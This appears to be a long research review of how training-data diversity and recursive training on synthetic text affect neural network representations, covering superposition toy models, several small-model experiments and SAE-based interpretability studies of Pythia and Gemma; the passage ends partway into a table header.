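When a network has two dimensions to represent five features, the number it represents depends on how often each feature is absent. If the features are always present, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. If each is absent 80% of the time, it represents the four most important as two pairs of opposite directions and drops the fifth. At 90%, it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon.

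A simpler case shows how frequency matters. Suppose a network has one dimension for two equally important features. The features are independent, and each is either 0 or 1. The common one is present with probability $p$ and the rare one with probability $q$. If the network stores only the common feature and predicts the average for the rare one, its expected error is $q(1-q)$. If it stores them in opposite directions, it makes errors only when both are present, and its expected error is $2pq$.

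| Frequencies | Error if it drops the rare feature | Error if they share the dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Common 10%, rare 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0020 |
| Common 60%, rare 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0120 |

The network should keep the rare feature in the first case and drop it in the second, although it is equally rare in both. Rarity makes a feature less useful but also less likely to interfere. Narrow training data could therefore cause the network to drop a rare feature by making a common one more frequent. Low importance can also cause the network to drop a feature. If the rare feature in the first row were a tenth as important, dropping it would add 0.00099 to the loss, while keeping it would add 0.0011.

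This suggests that a model trained on narrow data may learn less general representations because it loses rare concepts. Elhage and colleagues consider it very unclear how far their results apply to real networks. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) add in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that whether a network gives a feature its own dimension, makes it share dimensions with other features or drops it depends on the activation function, the objective and the distribution of the features.

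There is some evidence that language models rarely drop features completely. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used a similar toy model and controlled superposition through weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training. With strong weight decay, the network kept only the most frequent features. With weight decay reversed, it kept nearly all of them, but the rarer ones had weaker representations that overlapped more. Four families of open language models resembled the second case. If that is right, narrow data would be more likely to weaken a rare concept's representation than to remove it. But Liu and colleagues treated tokens as the features in these models and examined only the output weights, so the middle layers could be different.

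A model may also learn rare features sooner than one would expect. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, found that a toy network with a dimension for every feature learned the features in order of frequency. With half as many dimensions as features, it learned them all in parallel, because the features overlapped and this mixed their training signals. However, the network had a fixed random encoding, so it couldn't drop a rare feature to make room for a common one.

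### Would fewer features be easier to interpret?

If narrow data leaves a model with fewer features to store, those features might overlap less and be easier for researchers to isolate. This would help interpretability even as the model became less general. This is an inference from the toy models, and it holds only if narrow data reduces the number of features, fewer features means less overlap, and less overlap makes a real model easier to interpret.

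*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) supports the link between fewer features and less overlap. Toy models trained to resist adversarial inputs dropped more features, which reduced their superposition. But adversarial training caused the loss, not narrow data, and the paper leaves open whether real models would become more interpretable. Bereska and colleagues found that in image classifiers, adversarial training doesn't always reduce the number of features.

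A model might also have to lose most of its features before the overlap changed much. Liu and colleagues use a standard result for $N$ directions in $m$ dimensions, which states that the largest overlap between any two of them is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{N - m}{m(N - 1)}}$$

For a layer with 1,000 dimensions, this gives:

| Number of features | Minimum value of the largest overlap |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.0315 |
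| 10,000 | 0.0300 |
| 2,000 | 0.0224 |
| 1,000 | 0 |

Losing 90% of 100,000 features lowers the minimum overlap between features by only about 5%, and losing a few rare concepts would make almost no difference. This calculation is probably close for well-represented features, since their typical overlaps were close to the minimum in Liu and colleagues' toy models.

Narrow data could even increase overlap. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues mostly have independent features, but words and concepts occur together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a similar network to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in Wikipedia passages. When the network had little space or was trained with weight decay, it clustered related words together instead of spreading them apart. A passage that contains "December" is more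 likely to contain "Christmas", so an overlap between their directions helps the network recover both.

A network can represent data well with fewer directions when a few patterns explain most of the variation. If synthetic contracts always use "indemnify" alongside "hold harmless", a network is more likely to give the two terms nearly the same direction. They would then be harder to separate, which would make the network harder to interpret and cause errors on human contracts that use only one of them.

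Correlated concepts can also affect the SAE that researchers use to inspect the model. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) shows in a toy setting that an SAE can reconstruct activations more efficiently by using one latent for concepts that often occur together. An SAE trained on narrow text may therefore mix concepts that the model represents separately.

A rare feature may also become harder to interpret before it disappears. In the toy model of *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), as a sparse feature gradually loses importance, it goes from having its own dimension to sharing one, and then vanishes. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) tested a similar idea in small transformers trained on sequences from several random processes. It removed one type of data, gradually restored it, and found that more of that data could make the corresponding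 feature less entangled with the others. This is some evidence that underrepresented concepts are harder to isolate, although the experiment varied the share of one type of data, not the diversity of the whole set.

Shi and colleagues describe how random initial weights can lead one neuron to respond to several features, even when the layer has room for every feature. Training may not change this, so a model with fewer features would not necessarily have neurons that each respond to only one.

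### Observations that would separate these explanations

Suppose that a model trained on synthetic text no longer treats witness testimony differently from a written judgment. If a full probe on human text still detects the distinction as well as it does in a matched control trained on real data, repeated shrinkage may be the cause. Shrinkage reduces a pattern's influence on the predictions without removing it. Researchers could test this by training further generations on the same varied human passages, using the previous model's output probabilities as targets. If shrinkage is the cause, the problem should get worse with each generation even though the inputs stay equally diverse.

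If the probe fails, researchers could train a wider model on the same synthetic text. Extra width should help if the original model lacked room for the distinction, but not if nothing in the training text depends on it, because then no model could learn it from that text. Adding a modest amount of testimony should help in both cases, so that experiment alone wouldn't show which cause was responsible.

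The two predictions about interpretability are easiest to compare on concepts that remain common in the synthetic text. If reduced competition makes features cleaner, probes on one or two SAE latents should do better than in the control model. If stronger correlations push related features together, those probes should do worse, especially on passages where only one of two usually paired concepts appears. Both models' SAEs should be trained on the same broad human text. If few-latent probes do better on common concepts and full probes do worse on rare ones, that would be good evidence for the simple superposition argument, since the task diversity and self-distillation arguments don't predict both results together.

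## Experiments that vary data diversity and inspect the features

The most direct evidence on whether narrow data produces worse features comes from experiments in which researchers control the diversity of the training data and then examine the model's internal representations. Most use tiny models and artificial data, because nobody can change the diversity of a web crawl while holding everything else about it fixed.

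### Learning a fact in one context or in nine

Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, built a miniature language from facts and templates. There are 100 facts, each an arbitrary pair of tokens that could stand for a country and its capital. The ten templates are like different ways of writing a passage. Each one reserves two positions in a 50-token sequence, one in each half, and has a Markov chain for filling the other 48 from a set of three filler tokens. In a Markov chain, the probability of each token depends only on the previous one. To make a training sequence, a program picks a template, generates the filler and puts the two tokens of a fact in the reserved positions.

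The diversity setting, DIV, is the share of the ten templates in which each fact appears during training. At DIV = 0.1, "France" appears with "Paris" in only one template, and at DIV = 0.9 in nine. Every fact and every template appears about equally often at both settings, so only the number of fact-template combinations changes. This avoids the usual problem that a more diverse dataset is also larger, less repetitive or better written.

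The main model is a transformer with four layers and 32 activations per token. In the test, it receives the first half of a sequence, including the first token of a fact, and writes the second half. A good completion places a fact token in the reserved position and nowhere else, uses the correct token there, and follows the template's rules for filler. Behnia and colleagues scored these three criteria separately, on combinations of fact and template from the training data and on combinations absent from it.

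By the end of training, the models did perfectly on familiar combinations at every level of diversity. On new combinations, the effect of low diversity depended on how the templates differed:

| How the templates differ | What goes wrong on new combinations at low diversity |
|---|---|
| Filler rules only | Filler gets worse with long training, but the model learns the facts with a slight delay |
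| Reserved positions only | Recall of facts fails badly, and placing them is slow or fails |
| Both | Filler, placement and recall all suffer |

When every template puts the facts in the same place, position is a reliable cue, and one template per fact is nearly enough for a model to learn them. So low diversity does the most harm when it ties a fact to some detail of its context that later changes. For example, if a rewriting model always mentioned a country's capital in the opening sentence, a model trained on its text might have trouble using the fact anywhere else.

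Models need more training to benefit from high diversity. After about 3,000 steps, models trained at intermediate diversity recalled the most facts. By 16,000 steps the high-diversity models had overtaken them, while most of the models trained at very low diversity never recovered. Models with one and ten layers showed the same pattern, so extra layers didn't make up for the lack of diversity.

### Which parts of the network go wrong

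A model could fail on new combinations because its features are poor or because its last layer misuses good ones. To tell which, Behnia and colleagues took a model trained at DIV = 0.1, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer from scratch at DIV = 0.9. Performance barely improved, so the final activations either lacked the necessary information or held it in a form the last layer could not use.

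They also tried the reverse, freezing the body of a model trained at DIV = 0.9 and retraining only the last layer at DIV = 0.1. This time the model reached perfect scores, even though its new last layer had seen each fact in only one template. The frozen body had already trained on at least eight of the nine templates that the new layer was missing for each fact, which makes the result a little less impressive. Still, it shows that a last layer can generalize from narrow data if the features it receives are good.

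Further narrow training degraded those features. When Behnia and colleagues unfroze the body and trained the whole network at DIV = 0.1, performance fell. The decline is clearest in a one-layer version, which started with perfect scores and then got worse on all three measures. The original features already fitted the narrow data perfectly, so minimizing the training loss did not require changing them.

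Behnia and colleagues make the same point about models trained on narrow data from the start. General features would minimise the training loss at every level of diversity, but at low diversity other features would too, and models tend to learn those instead. This resembles the task-diversity theorem, where a flawed representation can perform as well as a good one on narrow tasks. The damage from continued training matters in practice because developers fine-tune at the end, often on synthetic answers, though we can't infer from a 32-dimensional network how much a full-size model would lose.

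To locate the problem, Behnia and colleagues trained new models at DIV = 0.1 with some components taken from a model trained at DIV = 0.9. They tried the token embeddings (the list of numbers each token starts with), the attention patterns (which earlier tokens the model draws on at each position), the MLPs (the blocks that process each position separately) and the last layer. They copied and froze the weights of most components, but for attention they supplied the patterns the high-diversity model computed on the same input. The table gives scores on new combinations after 10,000 of the 30,000 training steps, with templates that differ in both filler and positions. Lower filler error is better.

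| Taken from the high-diversity model | Filler error | Facts recalled | Placement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.74 | 47.6% | 54.5% |
| MLPs | 0.64 | 36.7% | 57.1% |
| Last layer | 0.75 | 60.0% | 58.8% |
| Attention patterns | 0.17 | 32.0% | 97.1% |
| Token embeddings | 0.01 | 5.4% | 99.4% |
| Attention patterns and last layer | 0.11 | 83.5% | 99.1% |
| Token embeddings and last layer | 0.00 | 88.8% | 99.5% |
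| All three | 0.00 | 96.3% | 99.9% |

The placement score of 54.5% in the first row is close to the roughly 48% that a model would get by putting its one fact token in the wrong place every time, because half the score is for using filler everywhere else. But the recall score counts a correct fact wherever it appears. The ordinary low-diversity model therefore often produced the right fact in the wrong place, probably where that fact had always appeared in training.

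Good token embeddings had the opposite effect. The model put a fact in the right place almost every time, but it was usually the wrong fact. Recall became reliable only when the last layer also came from the high-diversity model. At the end of training, too, neither better features nor a better last layer was enough alone. The last layer also seems to be why diverse data takes longer to learn, since recall improved at about the same pace at every level of diversity when the model started with a good last layer.

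An improvement after a swap doesn't prove that low diversity damaged the replaced component. The replacement comes from the high-diversity model, which trained on most of the missing combinations, so it may already encode some of them. The last-layer test is stronger evidence of poor features, because the new layer trained on the wide data and still failed.

### Concentrated or spread out

Behnia and colleagues made two measurements that bear on whether low-diversity features are also harder to interpret, both with templates that differ only in position. In one, they recorded the activations at the first token of each fact and calculated a silhouette score, which is near 1 when items with the same label form tight, separate clusters and near 0 when the clusters overlap. Activations clustered by fact at every level of diversity, including on new combinations, so even the least diverse training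 had not erased the facts. Clustering by template weakened as diversity rose. In a model trained on more diverse data, the representation of "France" depends less on the passage around it, so a probe fitted on one kind of passage should be more likely to work on another.

In the other measurement, they switched off the model's 16 attention heads one at a time. These heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. At DIV = 0.1, all the heads mattered about equally for every fact, while at DIV = 0.9, certain heads mattered a great deal for certain facts. It would therefore be easier to find where the model handles a particular fact if it was trained on diverse data.

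An earlier study, *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024), found almost the opposite for neurons. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of ten-state Markov chains, and varied diversity by changing the number of chains from 4 to 2,048. A model can predict these sequences by memorising the chains and identifying which one produced the sequence. It can also use a more general method and count what has followed each state so far in the sequence. Only counting works well on chains that were not in the training data, and models learned to count only when there were enough chains. In one comparison fairly early in training, the gap in performance between familiar and new chains almost disappeared above 64 chains.

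Park and colleagues then examined the 256 neurons in the last MLP. Each neuron makes some tokens more likely and others less likely, and the researchers converted this effect into a probability distribution. They compared these distributions with the rows of the chains, each of which gives the probabilities of what follows one state. The table shows the average distance between a row and the closest neuron's distribution. A perfect match would have a distance of 0, and an untrained model had an average of 0.34.

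| Chains in training | Rows in total | Distance for training chains | Distance for new chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 64 | 640 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 2,048 | 20,480 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

With four chains, single neurons stored individual rows, and only a few neurons were active at once. With 2,048 chains, activity spread across many more neurons, and it took a combination of them to reproduce a row. Park and colleagues describe this analysis as preliminary.

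The low-diversity model is easier to interpret if interpretability means that each neuron stands for one thing, but it is also the model that fails on new chains. It resembles the hypothetical model trained on a single contract template, whose "legal" latent is clear but useless on a judge's ruling. This result counts against any simple claim that diverse data makes features more interpretable.

But the general method is also easy to see in the model's attention rather than its neurons. In versions of the model with one head per layer, the first head attends to the previous token. The second attends to the tokens that came right after earlier appearances of the current state, which is the information the model needs for counting. A researcher who examined only the MLP would wrongly conclude that diversity had made the model harder to understand, because the interpretable part had moved to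 the attention heads.

There is also a confound, because raising the number of chains both makes the data more varied and gives the model far more to store. A layer of 256 neurons has enough for each of 40 rows to have its own neuron, but not for each of 640, so we would expect some spreading from superposition alone. *Facts in Stats*, by contrast, keeps the number of facts at 100 and changes only the number of contexts per fact.

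The two studies may be compatible if extra content spreads representations out, while extra contexts for the same content make them more localised. This reading is tentative because it rests on two very small models and compares attention heads with neurons. If it is right, the effect of synthetic text on interpretability depends on which kind of variety the text lacks. Rewritten web pages keep most of the facts but lose some variety in wording, so they would tend to make features more diffuse. Synthetic text that drops whole topics could make the remaining features more localised.

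The study by Park and colleagues also suggests that no fixed amount of diversity is enough. With 64 chains, the model learned to count and then, with much longer training, gradually returned to the memorised chains, because these predict the training data slightly better. When they made the model four times as wide and kept the computing budget the same, counting appeared only with 16 times as many chains. A dataset varied enough for a small model might therefore be too narrow for a large one, which can memorise more.

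### Diversity as regularization

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2024), in *Data Diversity as Implicit Regularization*, looked for the effects of data diversity in a model's weights. They increased diversity mainly by augmentation, which alters existing examples by, for instance, adding noise to an image or replacing words with synonyms. They compared the effects with those of two standard ways to prevent overfitting, weight decay and dropout (switching off random neurons during training).

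Linear regression shows why these might be related. If $\lambda$ is the variance of the training inputs along some direction, weight decay of strength $\alpha$ multiplies the fitted weight by $\lambda/(\lambda + \alpha)$, the same kind of shrinkage as in self-distillation. Adding independent noise of variance $\alpha$ to the inputs raises their variance to $\lambda + \alpha$, which shrinks the weight by the same factor. Both methods therefore reduce a model's reliance on directions in which the data hardly varies.

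For real networks, Ba and colleagues multiplied each layer's weight matrix by its own transpose and calculated the eigenvalues of the result, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in each direction. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that links images and text, on four image datasets. They trained a small image classifier from scratch and fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to recognise complaints in a set of about 3,000 tweets.

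Weight decay made the weights smaller in every layer. Dropout and augmentation both made them larger in the early layers and smaller in the later ones, so in this respect diversity acts more like dropout than like weight decay. The similarity is mostly in the overall size of the weights. The three methods did not differ significantly on two measures of the *shape* of the spectrum, which are probably more relevant to what a layer has learned.

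Ba and colleagues found that accuracy was usually higher with more diverse data when they measured diversity with embeddings. Diversity measured in raw pixels predicted accuracy poorly. On the tweets, though, very high diversity could reduce accuracy, which they attribute to variation that adds no new information.

Their results with synthetic text resembled those on replacement and accumulation. Accuracy fell once tweets written by GPT-4o replaced more than half of the real ones. When they kept only synthetic tweets that an existing classifier labelled correctly, they could replace up to 70% of the real ones. Adding synthetic tweets without removing real ones did no harm, even when there were equal numbers of each.

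This study is weak evidence about features. Augmentation varies existing examples rather than adding new ones, and several of the fine-tuning sets are small. The eigenvalues also don't show what any layer encodes, because two networks with the same spectrum could represent different properties of a text.

### Synthetic images

Image models allow a test at a more realistic scale. In *Fake it till you make it*, Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues (2022) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make synthetic copies of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Prompts containing only a class name tended to produce similar pictures, with one object in the centre. To get more variety, they added a dictionary definition to the prompt or put the object in one of 365 settings. They also lowered the guidance scale, which controls how closely the generator follows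 the prompt. A lower value gives more varied images of slightly lower quality.

They trained an image network from scratch on each collection and tested it on real photographs. To test transfer, they also retrained only the last layer on ten other tasks, including recognising aircraft models, flowers and textures.

| Training images (1,000 classes) | Accuracy on ImageNet photographs | Average transfer accuracy |
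|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, class definitions, guidance 7.5 | 26.2% | 63.0% |
| Synthetic, varied settings, guidance 7.5 | 30.1% | 64.1% |
| Synthetic, class definitions, guidance 2 | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Real photographs, stronger of two baselines | 80.1% | 66.5% |

The first and third rows use the same prompts and the same number of images, so the 5.4-point gain in transfer accuracy must come from the guidance scale. The most obvious reason is that lower guidance produces more varied images. This is some of the best evidence that more diverse synthetic data leads to more general features, but it isn't conclusive. High guidance also tends to make images look exaggerated and unnatural, so the low-guidance images may have been closer to real photographs.

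The third row also shows that a network's outputs can be a misleading guide to its features. This network recognised the original classes far less well than the one trained on photographs, yet its features transferred slightly better. When Sariyildiz and colleagues kept its features fixed and trained a new linear classifier on real ImageNet photographs, accuracy rose from 42.9% to 70.4%, so most of the apparent damage was in the last layer. In *Facts in Stats*, retraining the last layer on diverse data hardly helped. A poor score after training on synthetic data can therefore come from either the last layer or the features.

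The comparison with real photographs is less fair than the one between synthetic sets. The two baselines in the 1,000-class experiment were existing networks with different training recipes. Sariyildiz and colleagues used heavy augmentation, which in a smaller experiment added 14.6 points for synthetic images and only 0.8 for real ones. In 100-class experiments that used the same recipe for both, synthetic images gave better transfer than photographs only when there were many more of them. With 50 times as many, average transfer accuracy was 63.2%, compared with 58.4% for the photographs. The generator had learned from a vast collection of captioned web images, so much of the variety in its output came from real pictures.

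Sariyildiz and colleagues also measured sparsity in the 100-class networks, which is the share of the 2,048 final activations that are almost zero for a typical image. Sparsity was lowest after training on images made from class names alone, higher when the prompts added varied settings, and higher again for a set with ten times as many images. The network trained on real photographs had the sparsest features.

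Only the first two synthetic sets are the same size, so the third step could be an effect of quantity. The direction of change still fits the idea that extra contexts make representations more localised, since all four networks learned the same 100 classes. In Park and colleagues' experiments, where more varied data also had more content, activity spread out instead. Sparse activations are not necessarily interpretable, because a unit that is active on 2% of images might respond to dogs or to an arbitrary mixture of dogs, bridges and soup. Sariyildiz and colleagues did not test what individual units respond to.

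### Cases where narrow data seems to help

Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, found that training first on nothing but logic exercises can give a language model a good start, which suggests that narrow data does not always produce poor features. They trained a model on about 2.5 billion tokens of formal derivations, in which each line follows from earlier lines by a rule of logic. A program, rather than a language model, generated this synthetic data from 247 rule patterns. They then discarded the parts of the model tied to the logical symbols and trained the rest on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text.

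The model with 254 million parameters averaged 87.4% on 17 simple language tasks, compared with 77.3% for a model trained only on the web text. It reached 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of web text. Perplexity on held-out web text hardly differed, at 11.07 and 11.18.

The models differed more internally. For most of training, the logic-trained model had a lower effective rank in its middle and upper layers, with more of the variance in a few directions. It also lost less performance under pruning, in which researchers set the least important weights to zero. Removing 40% of the weights lowered its average score by 14.4%, compared with 24.7% for the ordinary model. A compressed representation accompanied better performance here, which is another reason not to treat a fall in rank as damage.

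The evidence has two weaknesses. Cheng and colleagues had the resources for only one full training run per condition. They also kept only the language tasks on which at least one model with symbolic pretraining reached 80%. This rule would discard a task on which only the ordinary model did well, so it probably exaggerates the benefit.

The result conflicts less with *Facts in Stats* than it first appears to. The narrow data came first and made up only about 2% of training, so the varied text that followed could correct any features that were too specific. In *Facts in Stats*, narrow data at the end of training damaged good features. Formal derivations are also narrow only in some respects. They contain no everyday vocabulary or facts about the world, but they are structurally richer than the other symbolic data that Cheng and colleagues tested for comparison. Models that first trained on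 nested brackets averaged 80.3%, and those that first trained on procedures such as sorting averaged 76.8%, slightly below the model with no symbolic training.

TinyStories, the set of model-written children's stories, is a possible counterexample on interpretability. Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li, who created it in 2023, argued that small models trained on these stories are easier to interpret than larger language models. Some neurons in their models responded to words with a common role in a story, such as introducing the main character. They found the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much larger model trained on web text, harder to interpret.

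That comparison changes both the model's size and its training data, so it can't show that simple text was responsible. A fair test would train the same small architecture on ordinary web text and score both models' neurons the same way. TinyStories is also narrow only in some respects. Its vocabulary is tiny, but Eldan and Li asked for a random combination of words in each story to keep the plots varied.

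### Mixed results from more kinds of synthetic data

Text embedders are models built to produce useful representations, and developers often train them on synthetic examples to make them more general. *Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* (2025) tests whether this works. The researchers used Llama models to generate about 500,000 training examples and added them to public data. On MTEB, a collection of 56 datasets covering seven kinds of task, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter embedder rose from 65.4 to 66.9, and that of a smaller embedder rose by 5.1 points.

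They then split the synthetic data into four types, according to whether each example pairs short texts, long texts or one of each. They trained one embedder on each of the 16 possible combinations of these types, plus the public data. The effect of a type is the average score of the eight embedders trained on it minus the average score of the eight that were not.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, examples that match a long query with a short text raised classification scores by 6.65 points and clustering scores by 1.19. The clustering gain came mostly from two datasets that involve grouping longer texts. Examples that match a short query with a long text raised scores for ranking search results by 0.27 points but lowered sentence-similarity scores by 1.34. Pairs of short texts brought no significant improvement in any category. A smaller embedding model showed similar trade-offs.

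These task scores measure how useful the embeddings are, not what changed inside them. Adding a type also means adding more examples, so the experiment can't separate the effects of variety and quantity. The drop in sentence-similarity scores is still informative because it happened when the training data became both larger and more varied. Extra variety improved the representation only for some uses, and which ones depended on the kind of example added.

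## Looking inside models trained on their own output

Unlike most studies of recursive training, *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* tracks the features of two open language models through five generations of training on their own text. In the smaller model, common concepts became harder to isolate, although the information about them was still present. In the larger model, they did not consistently become harder to isolate.

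### Five generations and a control

The researchers used Pythia-160M and the much larger Gemma-2-2B. In each generation, the current model wrote about 5.1 million tokens and then trained on them once, with no human text added. The next generation continued from the updated weights. As a matched real-data control, a second copy of each model went through five rounds with the same number of tokens and training steps, but trained on fresh slices of the Pile, a large public text collection.

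The model generated each synthetic passage from only a start marker, so no prompt fixed its subject. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 1 and let the model pick any token, however unlikely. Any loss of diversity in the text would therefore have to come from what the model had learned, not from the sampling method.

Damage can build up here in the weights as well as in the text. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, it could build up only in the text, because they restarted from the same base model every time.

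By the fifth generation, perplexity on held-out Pile text was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma. The perplexity of Pythia's control also rose at first, from 23.2 to about 30, even though Pythia had already been trained on the Pile. Some of the harm to Pythia therefore came from the training recipe, and only the gap between the control and the copy trained on synthetic text measures the harm from that text.

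The smaller gap in Gemma is weak evidence that larger models resist the damage better, because Gemma may have changed less during training. It was trained with a lower learning rate and in a 16-bit number format that can round very small weight updates to zero.

### Frozen and refitted SAEs

The researchers applied SAEs fitted to the original models to every later generation. For Pythia, they examined the eighth of twelve layers, using three SAE designs and dictionaries of 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 latents. For Gemma, they used one design at an early, a middle and a late layer. They tested each SAE frozen and after fine-tuning it on the new model's activations, and compared the results with the control at the same generation.

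The frozen SAEs fitted Pythia worse with every generation, as reconstruction error rose and more latents were active per token. This happened for every dictionary size and design, and the largest dictionary did worst. In Gemma, the early layer hardly changed, the middle layer changed moderately, and the late layer showed a large gap that kept growing.

The researchers suggest that early layers mostly encode properties of tokens, which human and synthetic text share, while later layers encode meaning and may be more sensitive to less diverse text. They did not test this. A simpler explanation is that each layer builds on the ones before it, so activations in later layers reflect changes to many more weights.

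Fine-tuning the SAEs closed most of the reconstruction gap in Pythia and nearly all of it in Gemma, even at the late layer. The new activations were therefore about as easy to reconstruct as the control's, and the gap came mainly from the SAEs' outdated dictionaries. If reconstruction were all that mattered, a developer who monitors a model with an SAE could fix the problem by refitting the SAE.

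Reconstruction doesn't show whether single latents still stand for single concepts. To test this, the researchers trained probes on 35 yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a biography describes a nurse, whether a product review is positive, or whether the text is in a particular human or programming language. Each probe used one, two, five or all the latents. They also ran the two causal tests, deleting latents and checking the effect on a classifier.

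| Test with a refitted SAE | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Most of the gap closes | Almost all of the gap closes |
| Probes on a few latents | Still worse than the control, most of all with one latent | No consistent loss |
| Spurious correlation removal | Worse in most cases, and refitting does not reliably help | Worse in later generations, and refitting helps only in part |
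| Targeted probe perturbation | Little difference, in either direction | No clear pattern |

In Pythia, probes on all the SAE latents did about as well as those for the control, even when the SAE was frozen. The SAE still captured the information, but it was spread over more latents. For these concepts, the change seems to have reduced interpretability but not generality.

Gemma's results fit a simpler explanation, in which the features moved and the SAEs needed refitting. With frozen SAEs, concepts became hardest to isolate with a few latents at the middle layer, where the drop in probing performance was clearest and lasted longest. Refitting the SAEs repaired much of that drop. The middle layer was not the one whose activations moved most, however, and results at the late layer rose and fell with no trend. How far activations move would therefore be a poor guide to how much interpretability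 the model has lost.

The causal tests only partly support the Pythia result. Spurious correlation removal deletes the latents for a misleading cue, such as gender in a classifier of professions. This usually improved the classifier less in the self-trained Pythia than in its control. But targeted probe perturbation, which also depends on latents that separate concepts cleanly, showed almost no damage.

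### Why an SAE can reconstruct well and still scatter a concept

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* uses a simplified SAE to explain why reconstruction recovers. The simplified SAE is a linear autoencoder that keeps only a few directions of the activations. The autoencoder's error is the variance in the directions it discards, so keeping the directions with the most variance minimizes the error.

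Suppose that activations have two dimensions, with a variance of 9 along one direction and 1 along the other, and that the autoencoder keeps only one direction. It keeps the first, and its error is 1. Now suppose that further training turns the main direction by an angle $\theta$. A frozen autoencoder still keeps the old direction, and its error becomes

$$9\sin^2\theta + \cos^2\theta = 1 + 8\sin^2\theta$$

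The second term is the cost of using an outdated dictionary. If training on synthetic text turns the main direction by 30 degrees and training on real text turns it by 10, the errors are:

| | Synthetic text | Real text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen autoencoder | 3.00 | 1.24 | 1.76 |
| Refitted autoencoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

An outdated dictionary adds some reconstruction error for each model. In general, refitting reduces the gap between the two models' errors by exactly the difference between these added amounts. If a gap remains, one model's activations are harder to reconstruct, whichever directions the autoencoder keeps.

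Refitting would not help if training had only made the activations more variable. If the variances rose from 9 and 1 to 10 and 2, the best direction would stay the same, and the error would be 2 with or without refitting. The recovery in Pythia and Gemma therefore suggests that the important directions moved, but it doesn't prove it. A real SAE also has thresholds that determine when a latent is active, and fine-tuning can adjust those to a change of scale.

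The same simplified model shows why the recovery need not extend to single latents. Suppose two latents reconstruct the activations perfectly. The first is 1 for legal text and −1 for other text, and the second is 1 for formal text and −1 for chatty text. (Latents in most real SAEs are never negative, but linear ones can be.) Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new latents:

$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

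| Text | Original latents | Rotated latents |
|---|---|---|
| Formal contract | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 |
| Chatty post about a lawsuit | 1, −1 | 0, −1.41 |
| Formal physics paper | −1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| Chatty recipe | −1, −1 | −1.41, 0 |

Reconstruction is still perfect, because the new axes cover the same plane. But while a probe on the first original latent always identified legal text correctly, the best cut-off on either rotated latent is right only 75% of the time if the four kinds of text are equally common. A probe that uses both rotated latents can still be right every time by taking the difference $z_1' - z_2'$, which is 1.41 for legal text and −1.41 for everything else.

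This is the pattern in Pythia, where probes on one latent got worse and probes on all of them did not. As the researchers acknowledge, the argument shows only that such a change is possible. It also leaves out that SAE training, unlike that of a linear autoencoder, rewards using few latents at a time. In this example, training would therefore favor the rotated axes, which need one non-zero latent per text instead of two. Which axes an SAE learns depends partly on which properties tend to occur together, and could shift if the model changes.

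### How far the Pythia result can be trusted

The scattering may come from the SAE rather than the model. The researchers fine-tuned the original SAE for each generation instead of training a new one. Because the self-trained model's activations had moved further than the control's, its SAE had more to relearn and may have ended up with latents that reconstruct activations well but mix concepts. Training several new SAEs on each model would test this. If the self-trained Pythia still needed more latents per concept, the change would probably be in the model.

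The study also trained each chain of models only once. Its error bars come from fine-tuning the SAE three times, so they leave out variation between chains. Even two controls trained on different slices of the Pile would differ somewhat in their few-latent probes, by an unknown amount. The steady growth of the damage is weaker evidence of a real effect than it appears, because each generation inherits the last one's weights, so an unlucky early change would persist.

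The probes test only common concepts, such as whether text is French or German, or whether a review is good or bad. Recursive training removes rare material first, so a model would have to be badly degraded before it lost these distinctions. The training and test examples for each probe also come from the same dataset. The finding that Pythia lost no information therefore holds for broad, easy distinctions in familiar text. It provides little evidence about rhetorical questions or unusual legal clauses, where one would expect the first losses.

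The researchers left human text out of the training mix after the start to isolate the effect of synthetic data, but developers don't train this way. In experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, keeping the original data stopped prediction error from rising. Keeping it might protect features as well, but a study that left it out can't show that.

The self-trained Pythia is a worse language model than its control. Concepts might also be harder to isolate in a model damaged in some other way, such as by too high a learning rate on human text. A second control with the same perplexity as the self-trained model would show whether the scattering is specific to synthetic text.

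### Was the text less diverse?

The study doesn't report any measure of how diverse its models' training text was. It mentions "distributional narrowing" only as a possible reason for the larger changes in Gemma's deeper layers. With this sampling method, it isn't safe to assume that the text became less diverse, even though model collapse usually involves a loss of variety.

In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) compared sampling methods over ten generations of training on synthetic Wikipedia-style text, using GPT-2 and a newer small model, SmolLM2. The table shows the change from the first generation to the last. The lexical diversity score is lower when a text repeats its own phrases, and human text scores 88.8. The last column shows how closely the overall distribution of generated text matches that of human text, with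 100 for a perfect match.

| Model and temperature | Perplexity on human text | Lexical diversity | Similarity to human text |
|---|---|---|---|
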